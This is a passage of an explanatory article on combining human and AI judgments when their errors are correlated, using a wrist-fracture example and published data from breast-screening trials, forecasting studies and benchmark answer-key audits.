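| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.914 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.904 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.906 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the best combination improves on the aid alone by about 60% less than it would if the evidence were independent. The doctor's weight falls to zero when r equals z_H/z_A, about 0.66 here. At that point, once we know the aid's evidence, the doctor's evidence is the same on average whether or not the wrist is broken.

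The weight becomes negative at higher correlations because the doctor's evidence then consists mostly of noise that also affects the aid. Suppose a shadow makes both readings look more like a fracture. If the doctor's reading points to a fracture more strongly than we would expect from the aid's, the shadow is probably to blame, so the best combination lowers the probability of a fracture. A hospital would need a precise estimate of r to use a negative weight safely. Even at r = 0.8, it would gain little, because the combination is right 90.6% of the time and the aid alone 90%.

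### Measurements of latent correlation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used a similar model to study image classification. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four noise levels to make 4,800 images, each belonging to one of 16 categories such as bear or clock. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and compared these with the outputs of five image-recognition networks. In their model, the person and the network each have a score for every category. The two scores are normally distributed and correlated, with one pair of averages for the correct category and another pair for all the others.

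The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. As a result, combining a person with a network could be more accurate than combining two people, even when the network was less accurate than the person, as long as their accuracies were fairly close. The networks are old, so the numbers may not apply to newer systems.

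Steyvers and colleagues also worked out that more correlation between a person and a machine makes their combination worse only while the correlation is lower than the weaker party's strength divided by the stronger party's. For the doctor and the aid, this ratio is 0.66, the same turning point as in the table. Above it, more correlation helps, because the weaker party's evidence becomes more useful for cancelling the noise they share.

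The experiment also showed that using confidence improved accuracy at the highest noise level. Combining only the person's and the network's classifications gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the network's confidence raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. The network's confidence helped more, probably because it covered all 16 categories, while a person rated only the category they chose.

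*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to groups of experts, modeling the correlation between them to decide when asking another one is worthwhile.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured the correlation between people's forecasting errors and those of GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 when predicting the results of 43 social science experiments.

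The first figure may overstate how similarly people and models reason, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of yes/no events, half of which happen. Their forecasts vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The shared outcomes contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecasts contribute 0.01. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors would be 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though their forecasts were unrelated.

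Byun and Wilder also consider a person who doesn't know how closely an AI's predictions track the truth. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, giving its predictions a small weight is guaranteed to help on average. If the errors may be positively correlated, that guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person. Telling the model to reason against the usual view lowered the error correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the social science experiments, the only negative correlation that any of their prompts produced. This instruction made the model's own predictions less accurate, but combining them with people's forecasts gave slightly more accurate results.

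### When the AI has all of the human's evidence

Suppose the aid uses everything the doctor sees in the X-ray, plus fine details that the doctor can't see. If the aid gives each part its best weight, the latent correlation between the doctor and the aid is exactly z_H/z_A, or 0.66. At that correlation, the best way to combine their judgments gives the doctor's zero weight.

Suppose also that the aid states its exact confidence and that this confidence is calibrated, meaning that the aid is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90%. When the aid is 90% confident that a wrist is broken, the doctor disagrees 23% of the time whether the aid is right or wrong. The disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the aid's probability of error stays at 10%.

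If the aid reports only "fracture" or "no fracture", the doctor's disagreement becomes informative again. The doctor disagrees 45% of the time when the aid is 60% confident, but only 6% of the time when it is 99% confident. So although the doctor has no evidence that the aid lacks, a disagreement suggests that the aid's unreported confidence was low. Over all 1,000 wrists, the doctor disagrees with about 35 of the aid's 100 wrong answers and 135 of its 900 right ones. A disagreement therefore raises the probability that the aid is wrong from 0.10 to 35/170, or about 0.21.

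The doctor's confidence also matters when the doctor and the aid share only some of their evidence. In the next table, the aid is 90% confident that the wrist is broken and the doctor thinks it is intact. Both state calibrated confidence, and half of all wrists are broken.

| Doctor's confidence in "no fracture" | AI wrong, r = 0 | AI wrong, r = 0.3 | AI wrong, r = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
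| 90% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

If the doctor and the aid rely on independent evidence and are equally confident in opposite answers, each is equally likely to be right, even though the aid is more accurate on average. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the aid is more likely to be right when both are equally confident, but a doctor who is 99% sure is still more likely to be right than the aid. In the last column, even a very confident doctor should defer to the aid, because its answer already reflects whatever convinced the doctor.

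### Double-counting a calibrated AI

A hospital might combine the two answers by multiplying the aid's stated odds by the likelihood ratio of the doctor's answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed a method of this kind in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. It uses a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true answer, and assumes that the person's answer and the AI's probabilities are independent given the true answer.

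In the example where the aid has all the doctor's evidence, this method gives the wrong result whatever the doctor says. The aid is 90% confident of a fracture, so its odds are 9 to 1. Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of broken wrists and 80% of intact ones. If the doctor says "fracture", the method multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 97%. If the doctor says "no fracture", it divides them by 4, which gives 69%. The correct probability is 90% in both cases, because the aid's estimate already reflects the evidence behind the doctor's answer.

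Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove a general version of this result. If the person and the AI see the same information, the AI already gives the correct probability for every case, and the person does better than guessing, then the combined probabilities will be wrong, typically too extreme. If the two have separate information that is independent given the truth, the method doesn't count evidence twice, and a better-calibrated AI should improve the combination.

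One study adjusted a neural network's confidence to make it better or worse calibrated, then combined the network's output with human classifications from the 2022 image experiment, where people and networks saw the same pictures. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination.

In a second experiment, a network classified skin lesions from images, and other programs simulated the human. When the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated network gave the best combined result. When the simulated human saw only the same image as the network, the worst-calibrated network gave the most accurate combined result. Poor calibration can apparently offset some of the double-counting of shared evidence, but a hospital would do better to model the overlap than to rely on two errors cancelling.

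Models' stated confidence is often far from calibrated. In the photograph study by Tan and colleagues, people rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and their accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65% at level 5 to 29% at level 7, partly because six in seven of the images it judged were fake and it was often confident that fakes were real. Its answers were still informative. When the researchers combined each answer and its confidence into a single score for how fake an image looked, GPT-5.1 scored a fake above a real photograph 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A hospital with enough checked cases could use such scores to estimate how often the AI is right at each score level.

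## Measuring accuracies and shared errors

To find out how often its wrist aid is wrong when the aid and a person disagree, a hospital needs a record of both answers and a way to learn the right answer for at least some wrists. If it has checked enough disagreements, it can count how often the aid was wrong instead of using the formulas.

### Counting the disagreements

The hospital starts by logging two answers for every wrist. The doctor enters a first answer before the aid's output appears, and the aid analyses the image without the doctor's notes. The log should cover consecutive patients, because doctors who choose which cases to record may pick the surprising ones.

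Suppose the doctor and the aid disagree on 200 of 1,064 wrists. The hospital orders the better scan for all 200 and finds that the aid was wrong on 47 and the doctor on 153. The probability that the aid is wrong, given a disagreement, is 47/200, or 0.235. This estimate doesn't require knowing how accurate either one is overall. It also doesn't assume that the two err independently, because when they make the same error they agree, so those cases aren't among the 200.

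With 200 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.30. Halving its width would take about four times as many disagreements, or more than 4,000 logged wrists. The hospital should count each direction separately, which also widens the interval. Suppose the aid alone reported a fracture on 80 of the wrists and was wrong on 32, while the doctor alone reported one on 120 and the aid was wrong on 15. The aid's estimated error rates in these disagreements are then 0.40 (0.30 to 0.51) and 0.125 (0.08 to 0.20). These figures apply only to patients like the ones in the log, with a similar base rate.

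McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two parties who judged the same cases, also uses only the disagreements. A wrist that both get right adds one to each party's score, and a wrist that both get wrong adds nothing to either, so these cases cannot affect which score is higher. If the doctor and the aid were equally accurate, each would be wrong in about half of their disagreements. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

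(153 − 47)² / (153 + 47) = 56

If the person and the aid were equally accurate, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so the aid is almost certainly more accurate. If there had been only 12 disagreements, split 8 to 4, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. Thousands more cases in which the two agreed would not make the result any clearer.

The checked disagreements also show how far apart the two accuracies are. The doctor made 106 more errors than the aid in 1,064 cases, so the doctor's accuracy was about 0.10 lower. But the accuracies could be 0.90 and 0.80, or 0.95 and 0.85, depending on how many wrists both got wrong.

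### Finding the errors that both parties make

To fill in the rest of the four-outcome table, the hospital has to check some of the 864 wrists on which the doctor and the aid agreed. Suppose it scans a random 150 of them and finds that both were wrong on 10. Scaling up to all 864 gives about 58 shared errors.

| Outcome | Wrists | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 806 | Estimated from 150 scans |
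| Only the AI wrong | 47 | Counted |
| Only the human wrong | 153 | Counted |
| Both wrong | 58 | Estimated from 150 scans |

The table gives accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 and an error correlation of about 0.3. The correlation is much less certain than the figure for disagreements. Ten errors in 150 scans are compatible with about 32 to 102 shared errors among the 864 wrists, or error correlations from 0.17 to 0.42.

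A hospital that followed up only the disagreements might assume that every agreed answer was right. It would then overestimate the accuracy of both the doctor and the aid by about five percentage points. It would also conclude that they are never both wrong, although the doctor misjudges more than half of the wrists the aid gets wrong.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how many cases are needed to measure the errors shared by people and image-recognition programs. Researchers in that field often use a measure called error consistency. To calculate it, they take the share of cases in which both parties are right or both are wrong, subtract the share expected by chance, and divide by one minus the chance share. For a doctor and an aid who disagree on 18.8% of wrists, when 26% would be expected by chance, error consistency is (0.812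 − 0.74)/0.26, or 0.28, close to their error correlation of 0.3. If the two parties are equally accurate, it can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result.

In simulations where the true value was 0.5, the 95% intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. When the parties were very accurate, small samples also tended to give values that were too low, because the measure is zero whenever one party makes no errors in the sample. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing the same number of cases at random from the data, with repeats allowed, recalculating the measure, and doing this many times to see how much it varies. If several doctors read each wrist, the hospital should draw wrists at random and keep all the readings of each one together, since several readings of one difficult image are not separate evidence about difficult images in general.

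### Calculating shared errors from the disagreement rate

A hospital that already knows both accuracies can estimate the shared errors without checking any more wrists, as long as the question has only two answers. Each shared error removes two disagreements that independence would have produced, so

c = [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h) − observed disagreement rate] / 2

With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, the two would disagree on 26% of wrists if their errors were independent. If they disagree on 18.8% of the wrists in the log, then c = (0.26 − 0.188)/2 = 0.036. Dividing c by 0.12, as before, gives an error correlation of 0.3.

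The result is sensitive to small mistakes in the accuracies. An accuracy measured on 1,000 cases is typically uncertain by about two percentage points in either direction. The next table shows how mistakes of that size change the result when the disagreement rate is 18.8%.

| AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Covariance | Error correlation | AI wrong, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
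| 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.038 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.034 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The probability that the AI is wrong in a disagreement depends only on the disagreement rate and the gap between the two accuracies. If both accuracies are too high or too low by the same amount, that probability stays the same, although the error correlation changes a lot. If one is too high and the other too low, the probability changes while the correlation hardly moves. A disagreement rate measured on 1,000 wrists could also be off by about 2.4 points, enough to change the correlation by 0.1.

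Both accuracies should therefore come from the same wrists as the disagreement rate, or from very similar ones. A vendor's accuracy figure from an easier set of images would make shared errors look rarer than they are. Some mismatches are easy to spot because the disagreement rate cannot be smaller than the difference between the two accuracies. For example, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 differ by 20 percentage points, so they cannot both be right for a pair that disagrees on only 18.8% of wrists.

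The shortcut gives only the overall covariance. Corrada-Emmanuel's equations for pairs of classifiers have separate terms for present and absent cases, but in data from one group of patients these terms appear only as the weighted sum πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀. The hospital has to check whether some of the wrists are actually fractured to find out whether the doctor and the aid miss the same fractures or raise the same false alarms.

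### Estimating without any right answers

When checking the true answers is impossible or impractical, two raters' answers alone cannot show which of them is more accurate. Suppose half the wrists are broken, and the doctor and the aid are each as accurate on broken wrists as on intact ones. If they disagree on 18.8% of wrists, the log of their answers would look the same whether the aid was right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, or the other way round. The aid would be wrong in 23% of disagreements in the first case and 77% in the second.

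A log of yes/no answers from two parties supplies only three separate numbers, because the shares of the four possible answer combinations add up to one. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the base rate and each party's sensitivity and specificity. If the parties share errors, two covariances bring the number of unknowns to seven.

Statisticians treat the true state of each case as a hidden, or latent, class and estimate these quantities from the pattern of answers. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if they are applied to two populations with different base rates. The log then provides six numbers to estimate six unknowns, provided that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations and the tests err independently once the true state is fixed. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled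 Data* (Evans, 2022) extends the method from medical tests to AI classifiers.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two programs that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about 0.03 of the true rates. The fourth estimate was 0.31, while the true rate was 0.21.

For a doctor and an aid, the method has a more basic problem, because it assumes that they share no errors beyond what chance would produce. Adding a third rater doesn't necessarily help. If errors are independent in the balanced example above, any two raters' accuracies and their disagreement rate d satisfy

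1 − 2d = (2a − 1)(2h − 1)

With three raters there are three such equations and three accuracies to find. Suppose a second doctor is also right 80% of the time. The aid disagrees with each doctor on 26% of wrists, and the doctors disagree with each other on 32%. Solving the equations recovers the true accuracies, 90% for the aid and 80% for each doctor, provided all three raters do better than chance.

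Now suppose the two doctors trained together, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other but none with the aid's. They disagree on only 22.4% of wrists. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of 0.82 for the aid and 0.87 for the doctors. Because the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the calculation ranks them above the aid, even though the aid is the most accurate of the three.

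More elaborate models allow for such dependence and, according to *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025), can do so properly when there are three or more tests. The multivariate probit model estimates a full set of correlations among the tests, while the more widely used latent trait model restricts their pattern so that there are fewer quantities to estimate. Both models add unknowns, and a hospital with few raters has to supply assumptions or checked cases to estimate them.

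Kelly and colleagues also learn correlations from votes, but their model gives each expert a hidden set of probabilities for the possible answers, and treats these and the AI's stated probabilities as draws from one joint distribution. As experts vote on more cases, the model updates its estimate of how strongly each expert's views correlate with the other experts' and with the AI's. However, it predicts the experts' consensus and treats that as the truth, so if most of a hospital's radiologists misread an X-ray that the AI reads correctly, the AI's answer counts as an error.

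Logic can rule out some possibilities without a statistical model. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, while complete agreement rules out nothing. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so if a doctor and an aid disagree on 18.8% of wrists, one or both of them must be wrong on 9.4% or more.

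Comparing how often each party says "yes" can also show that they are not both highly accurate. Suppose the aid reports fractures in 400 of 1,000 wrists and the doctor in 200. Whatever the true number of fractures, they cannot both have a sensitivity and a specificity above 80%. If 250 wrists are broken, for example, the doctor must miss at least 50 of them, and the aid must raise false alarms on at least 150 of the other 750.

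Corrada-Emmanuel uses such constraints to build alarms that go off when no set of right answers would let every party meet a required standard. The alarms don't identify which party falls short, and they can't detect errors that everyone shares. He also suggests that experts who create an answer key should report what their disagreements imply about their accuracy. If two experts agree on 80% of the answers, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more.

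### Using an AI whose accuracy is uncertain

People are often unsure how accurate an AI is because right answers are hard to get. A scientist can easily collect an AI's predictions for hundreds of experiments and compare them with their own, but has to run the experiments to find out which predictions were right. Byun and Wilder's guarantee, mentioned earlier, is designed for this situation.

Their method starts with the person's forecast. It works out what the AI would usually predict given that forecast, and finds the difference between this and what the AI actually predicted. The person then moves their own forecast by a small multiple of the difference. This is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error, for every level of AI quality the person considers possible, if

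γ < δV

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and V is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error. If V is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, the method tolerates an error covariance of up to 0.2. If the person were more accurate and V were 0.2, the limit would be 0.1.

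A person who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth would not need this condition, because they could benefit from any information the AI added, even if they and the AI shared many errors. For yes/no decisions, Byun and Wilder propose a similarly cautious rule, which overrides the person only if doing so would be right even under the most pessimistic assumptions about the AI.

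The gains on real data were small. Compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, the best combination reduced the mean squared error by about 6% for the social science experiments and by less than 1% for the questions about future events.

### When the reference standard favours one party

Every count of who was wrong depends on the reference standard, and a biased standard can produce a precise but false result. Suppose the hospital asks a senior doctor to settle the 200 disagreements instead of ordering better scans. If the senior doctor wrongly sides with the first doctor in 20% of the 153 cases where the aid was right, the aid will appear to be wrong in 78 disagreements instead of 47. The estimate becomes 0.39, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.46 that excludes the true figure.

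*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) used a reference standard with this weakness. It compared an AI tool's findings with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tool and the reports differed in at least one respect on 546 scans. An experienced radiologist then reviewed those scans and agreed with the original report on all but two.

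The reviewing radiologist judged the AI wrong in 544 of 546 disagreements (99.6%), but saw both the AI's output and the original report and knew which was which. The verdicts were not checked against biopsies or follow-up scans. The radiologists who wrote the reports had also seen the AI's output, so the remaining disagreements were cases where they had already declined to follow it. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the output may have increased agreement and made the AI look more accurate than it was. It could also have raised the share of the remaining disagreements in which the AI was wrong.

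The study also defined disagreement broadly. To count as agreeing, the AI and the report had to match on whether there were nodules, how many, how large and where. On 206 of the 546 scans, they differed only about findings that would not affect the patient's care. Two of the examples described as missed "actionable" nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, although the study generally defined actionable nodules as 6 mm or larger. The tool may well have performed badly, but we cannot tell from these data how often the radiologists were wrong.

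Hiding which answer came from the AI would remove one source of bias. Waiting for evidence that neither the person nor the AI had is even better. For example, a later diagnosis can reveal a cancer that screening missed.

### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of AI models usually treat a human answer key as correct, so they count every disagreement as the AI's mistake. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that four physics benchmarks had marked wrong. After the review, only 12 counted as the model's errors. In 95 cases, the model's answer agreed with a correct key but the grading software failed to match them, often because the model had written the same formula differently. In the other 143, the question or the key was faulty.

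One question asked for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. The answer key gave −√2 because its author made an arithmetic slip in the last line, while the model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2. Other questions were ambiguous or left out necessary information, so the model was right and the key wrong in only some of the 143 cases.

This review could also have been biased, but in the AI's favour, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and gave different verdicts on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of those disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In 22 of the 196 cases (11%), one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, it would have been responsible for only a small share of the 250 rejected answers.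 For two further benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the official solution, which gives a more independent check.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update released the following month corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

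An AI's disagreement with an answer key is sometimes weaker evidence against the key. *Physics* (2025), which presents a set of university-level problems, describes a check of 157 reference answers for which two Qwen models had given the same alternative answer. Reviewers worked out the answers independently and confirmed only six errors in the key. The models were therefore wrong in about 96% of these disagreements, compared with 5% in the GPT-5.6-Sol review.

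The accuracies of the models and the answer keys probably explain much of the difference. The *Physics* key had already been audited, and one of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, was much weaker than GPT-5.6-Sol. Qwen3.8-27B scored 39% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 79% on the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked for questions about images on which every model with a usable answer chose the same option and the answer key gave a different one. It found 134 such questions among 1,500, but calls them only candidates for correction. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled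 the answers to break the link between the models.

Searching for disagreements also misses errors that the models share with the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 benchmarks and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They describe the number of faults they found as a lower bound, because every model might read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the key. Finding those faults would require checking a random sample of the questions on which every model agreed with the key, like the hospital's 150 extra scans.

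## The calculation on real data from breast screening

The records from a German breast-screening study are nearly the kind of log described above. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 15,356 women who enrolled between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists from a group of ten read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. The AI program, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 counted as a flag. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, a panel reviewed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The tests confirmed 115 breast cancers, so the base rate was about 0.75%.

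### From published totals to disagreements

The study reports totals for the AI, for an average radiologist and for the two combined, so we can find the disagreements by subtraction. The AI flagged 1,223 mammograms, 102 of which showed cancer. The average radiologist flagged 887, including 88 with cancer. Together they flagged 1,848 different mammograms. Since 1,223 + 887 = 2,110, both must have flagged 2,110 − 1,848 = 262 of them. That leaves 961 that only the AI flagged and 625 that only the radiologist flagged. Together they found about 110 cancers, which we can divide up in the same way.

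| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 961 | 22 | 2.3% |
| Only the radiologist | 625 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Both | 262 | 80 | 31% |
| Neither | 13,508 | 5 | 0.04% |

The other radiologist caught the five cancers in the last row. The table's counts are computed from published averages, so no individual radiologist had exactly this record. Lehnen and colleagues give 110 in one column and 111 in another for the number of cancers found by the AI or the average radiologist. They report elsewhere that the radiologist alone found 8.5 cancers on average, so the combined figure was probably 110.5, which could round either way. Using 111 would change each count of cancers in the table by one.

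When only the AI flagged a mammogram, the AI was wrong in 939 of 961 cases, or 97.7%. When only the radiologist flagged one, the radiologist was wrong in 617 of 625 cases, or 98.7%. As with the arthritis patients in the earlier example, whichever one flagged a case alone was nearly always wrong.

The AI was wrong in 60% of all 1,586 disagreements, but that average is a poor guide to either kind of disagreement. It is above half because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologist, 1,121 compared with 799, and healthy women far outnumbered women with cancer. The AI missed fewer cancers, 13 compared with 27.

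### Shared false alarms

A hospital might know the sensitivity and specificity of the AI and the radiologist, but not how often they make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would share 1,121 × 799 / 15,241, or about 59, false alarms among the 15,241 women without cancer. They actually shared about 182. Among the women with cancer, both would flag 102 × 88 / 115, or about 78, if their errors were independent, which is close to the actual 80.

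| Who flagged the mammogram | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, actual | Share with cancer, if independent | Share with cancer, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,062 | 939 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Only the radiologist | 740 | 617 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Both | 59 | 182 | 57% | 31% |

The 123 extra shared false alarms more than triple the number of healthy women whom both flagged. They also remove 123 false alarms from each group flagged by only one of them, but those groups were so large that this makes little difference. A hospital that assumed independence would judge disagreements almost correctly, but it would overestimate a woman's chance of cancer when both flagged her mammogram, putting it above one in two when it was actually less than one in three.

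Likelihood ratios show the same difference. The radiologist flagged 5% of all healthy women, but 16% of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged. Once the AI has flagged a mammogram, a flag from the radiologist therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 4.8, compared with 14.6 if the two made errors independently. If the radiologist doesn't flag it, the odds are multiplied by 0.26, compared with 0.25 under independence. Shared errors made the radiologist's agreement much weaker evidence of cancer, but hardly changed how much a disagreement lowers the odds.

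The error correlation among healthy women was only about 0.14. Even a correlation this small matters, because independent false alarms would rarely coincide, so a modest number of shared false alarms can exceed the number expected by chance.

The two radiologists shared far more false alarms with each other than either did with the AI. Together they raised 2 × 887 = 1,774 flags on only 1,403 different mammograms, so both must have flagged about 371. About 70 of those showed cancer, which leaves 301 shared false alarms, compared with the 42 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors on healthy women was about 0.34. Only 19% of the mammograms that both radiologists flagged showed cancer, compared with 31% of those that a radiologist and the AI both flagged.

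A radiologist and an AI may flag the same mammogram because of different findings. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of three-dimensional mammograms by Tara Shahrvini and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. The AI and the radiologists shared 13% of their false alarms, similar to the 10% in the German data. But at least one of their findings matched in only 46 of the 71 examinations that both wrongly flagged. In the other 25, they flagged the examination for different reasons.

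### Cancers that nobody found

The 115 cancers include only those that a radiologist or the AI flagged and later tests confirmed. If all three readers missed a cancer, the study counted the woman as healthy, and its follow-up was too short to correct this. The AI's sensitivity of 89% is therefore the share of these detected cancers that it flagged.

Longer follow-up can change such figures a great deal. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google program on mammograms from 115,973 women in the United Kingdom. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, but 54% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the original screening.

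The rate of interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening and before the next one, gives an idea of how many cancers the German study might have missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that a large trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. At those rates, about 25 of the German women would have had a cancer that no reader flagged.

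Adding 25 shared misses would raise the error correlation among women with cancer from about 0.1 to about 0.5. The shares of flagged mammograms that showed cancer would stay the same, because neither the AI nor the radiologist flagged these women. But sensitivity would fall to 73% for the AI and 63% for the radiologist, which would change the shares predicted if errors were independent. Those predictions would be 3.5% for mammograms flagged only by the AI, 3.1% for those flagged only by the radiologist, and 52% for those flagged by both.

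So part of the reason the independence formula predicted the disagreements almost perfectly is that the study could not detect these cancers. When they are included, the formula's predictions are one or two percentage points too high for lone flags and still off by about 21 points for joint flags.

Some cancers may also have been missed among the women who were flagged. The panel dismissed 1,426 of the 2,264 flagged mammograms without further tests, and the study counts all of these as false alarms. The panel could see the AI's output when it made those decisions, so the output may have influenced which women were tested further.

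### Different tumours, different errors

The AI and the radiologists tended to find different types of cancer. The AI found 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, which begin in the milk-producing glands, while the average radiologist found seven. But the AI found only eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks three receptors doctors use to choose treatments, while the average radiologist found 10. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

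Most of the AI's advantage came from tumours that are sensitive to hormones and usually grow slowly. Among 59 of these, the AI alone found 16.5 on average and the radiologist alone found 3.5. Among the 40 other invasive cancers, the AI alone found three and the radiologist alone found four. The AI's extra detections may therefore matter less to patients than detecting the same number of aggressive cancers would, and some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm.

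A radiologist can't use the type of tumour to decide who is probably wrong, because only a biopsy reveals it. The appearance of the suspicious area on the mammogram is more useful. Among cancers that appeared as a distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, the AI alone found 11 and the radiologist alone found two. Among those that appeared as a simple mass, the AI alone found 5.5 and the radiologist alone found 4.5.

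These counts favour the AI on distortions, but they include only cancers. To estimate how often a lone flag for a distortion is wrong, a hospital would also need to know how many healthy women the AI flagged for the same reason. Lehnen and colleagues provide some evidence about wrong flags for calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. None of the mammograms that the AI flagged only for calcifications, with a score below 75 out of 100 for the suspicious area, turned out to show cancer. They chose this cut-off after seeing the results, so a hospital should check it on new cases before using it to dismiss flags.

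### The ScreenTrustCAD trial and the recall step

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm followed a similar procedure with a different AI program, made by Lunit. Its main result was that one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (Karolinska Institutet, 2023). *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happened to the mammograms on which the readers disagreed. Of the 54,991 women screened, 5,489 had a mammogram that at least one reader flagged. As in Germany, a panel discussed these and decided whom to recall.

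The last two columns below give the number of cancers divided by the number of flagged mammograms. The German figures come from further subtractions like those above.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancer among recalled | Cancer among flagged | Same, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
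| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (39%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% | 13% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (83%) | 137 | 34% | 28% | 41% |

Even when both radiologists independently flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, doctors confirmed cancer in less than 2% of cases in either country, so the AI was right in nearly all of these disagreements.

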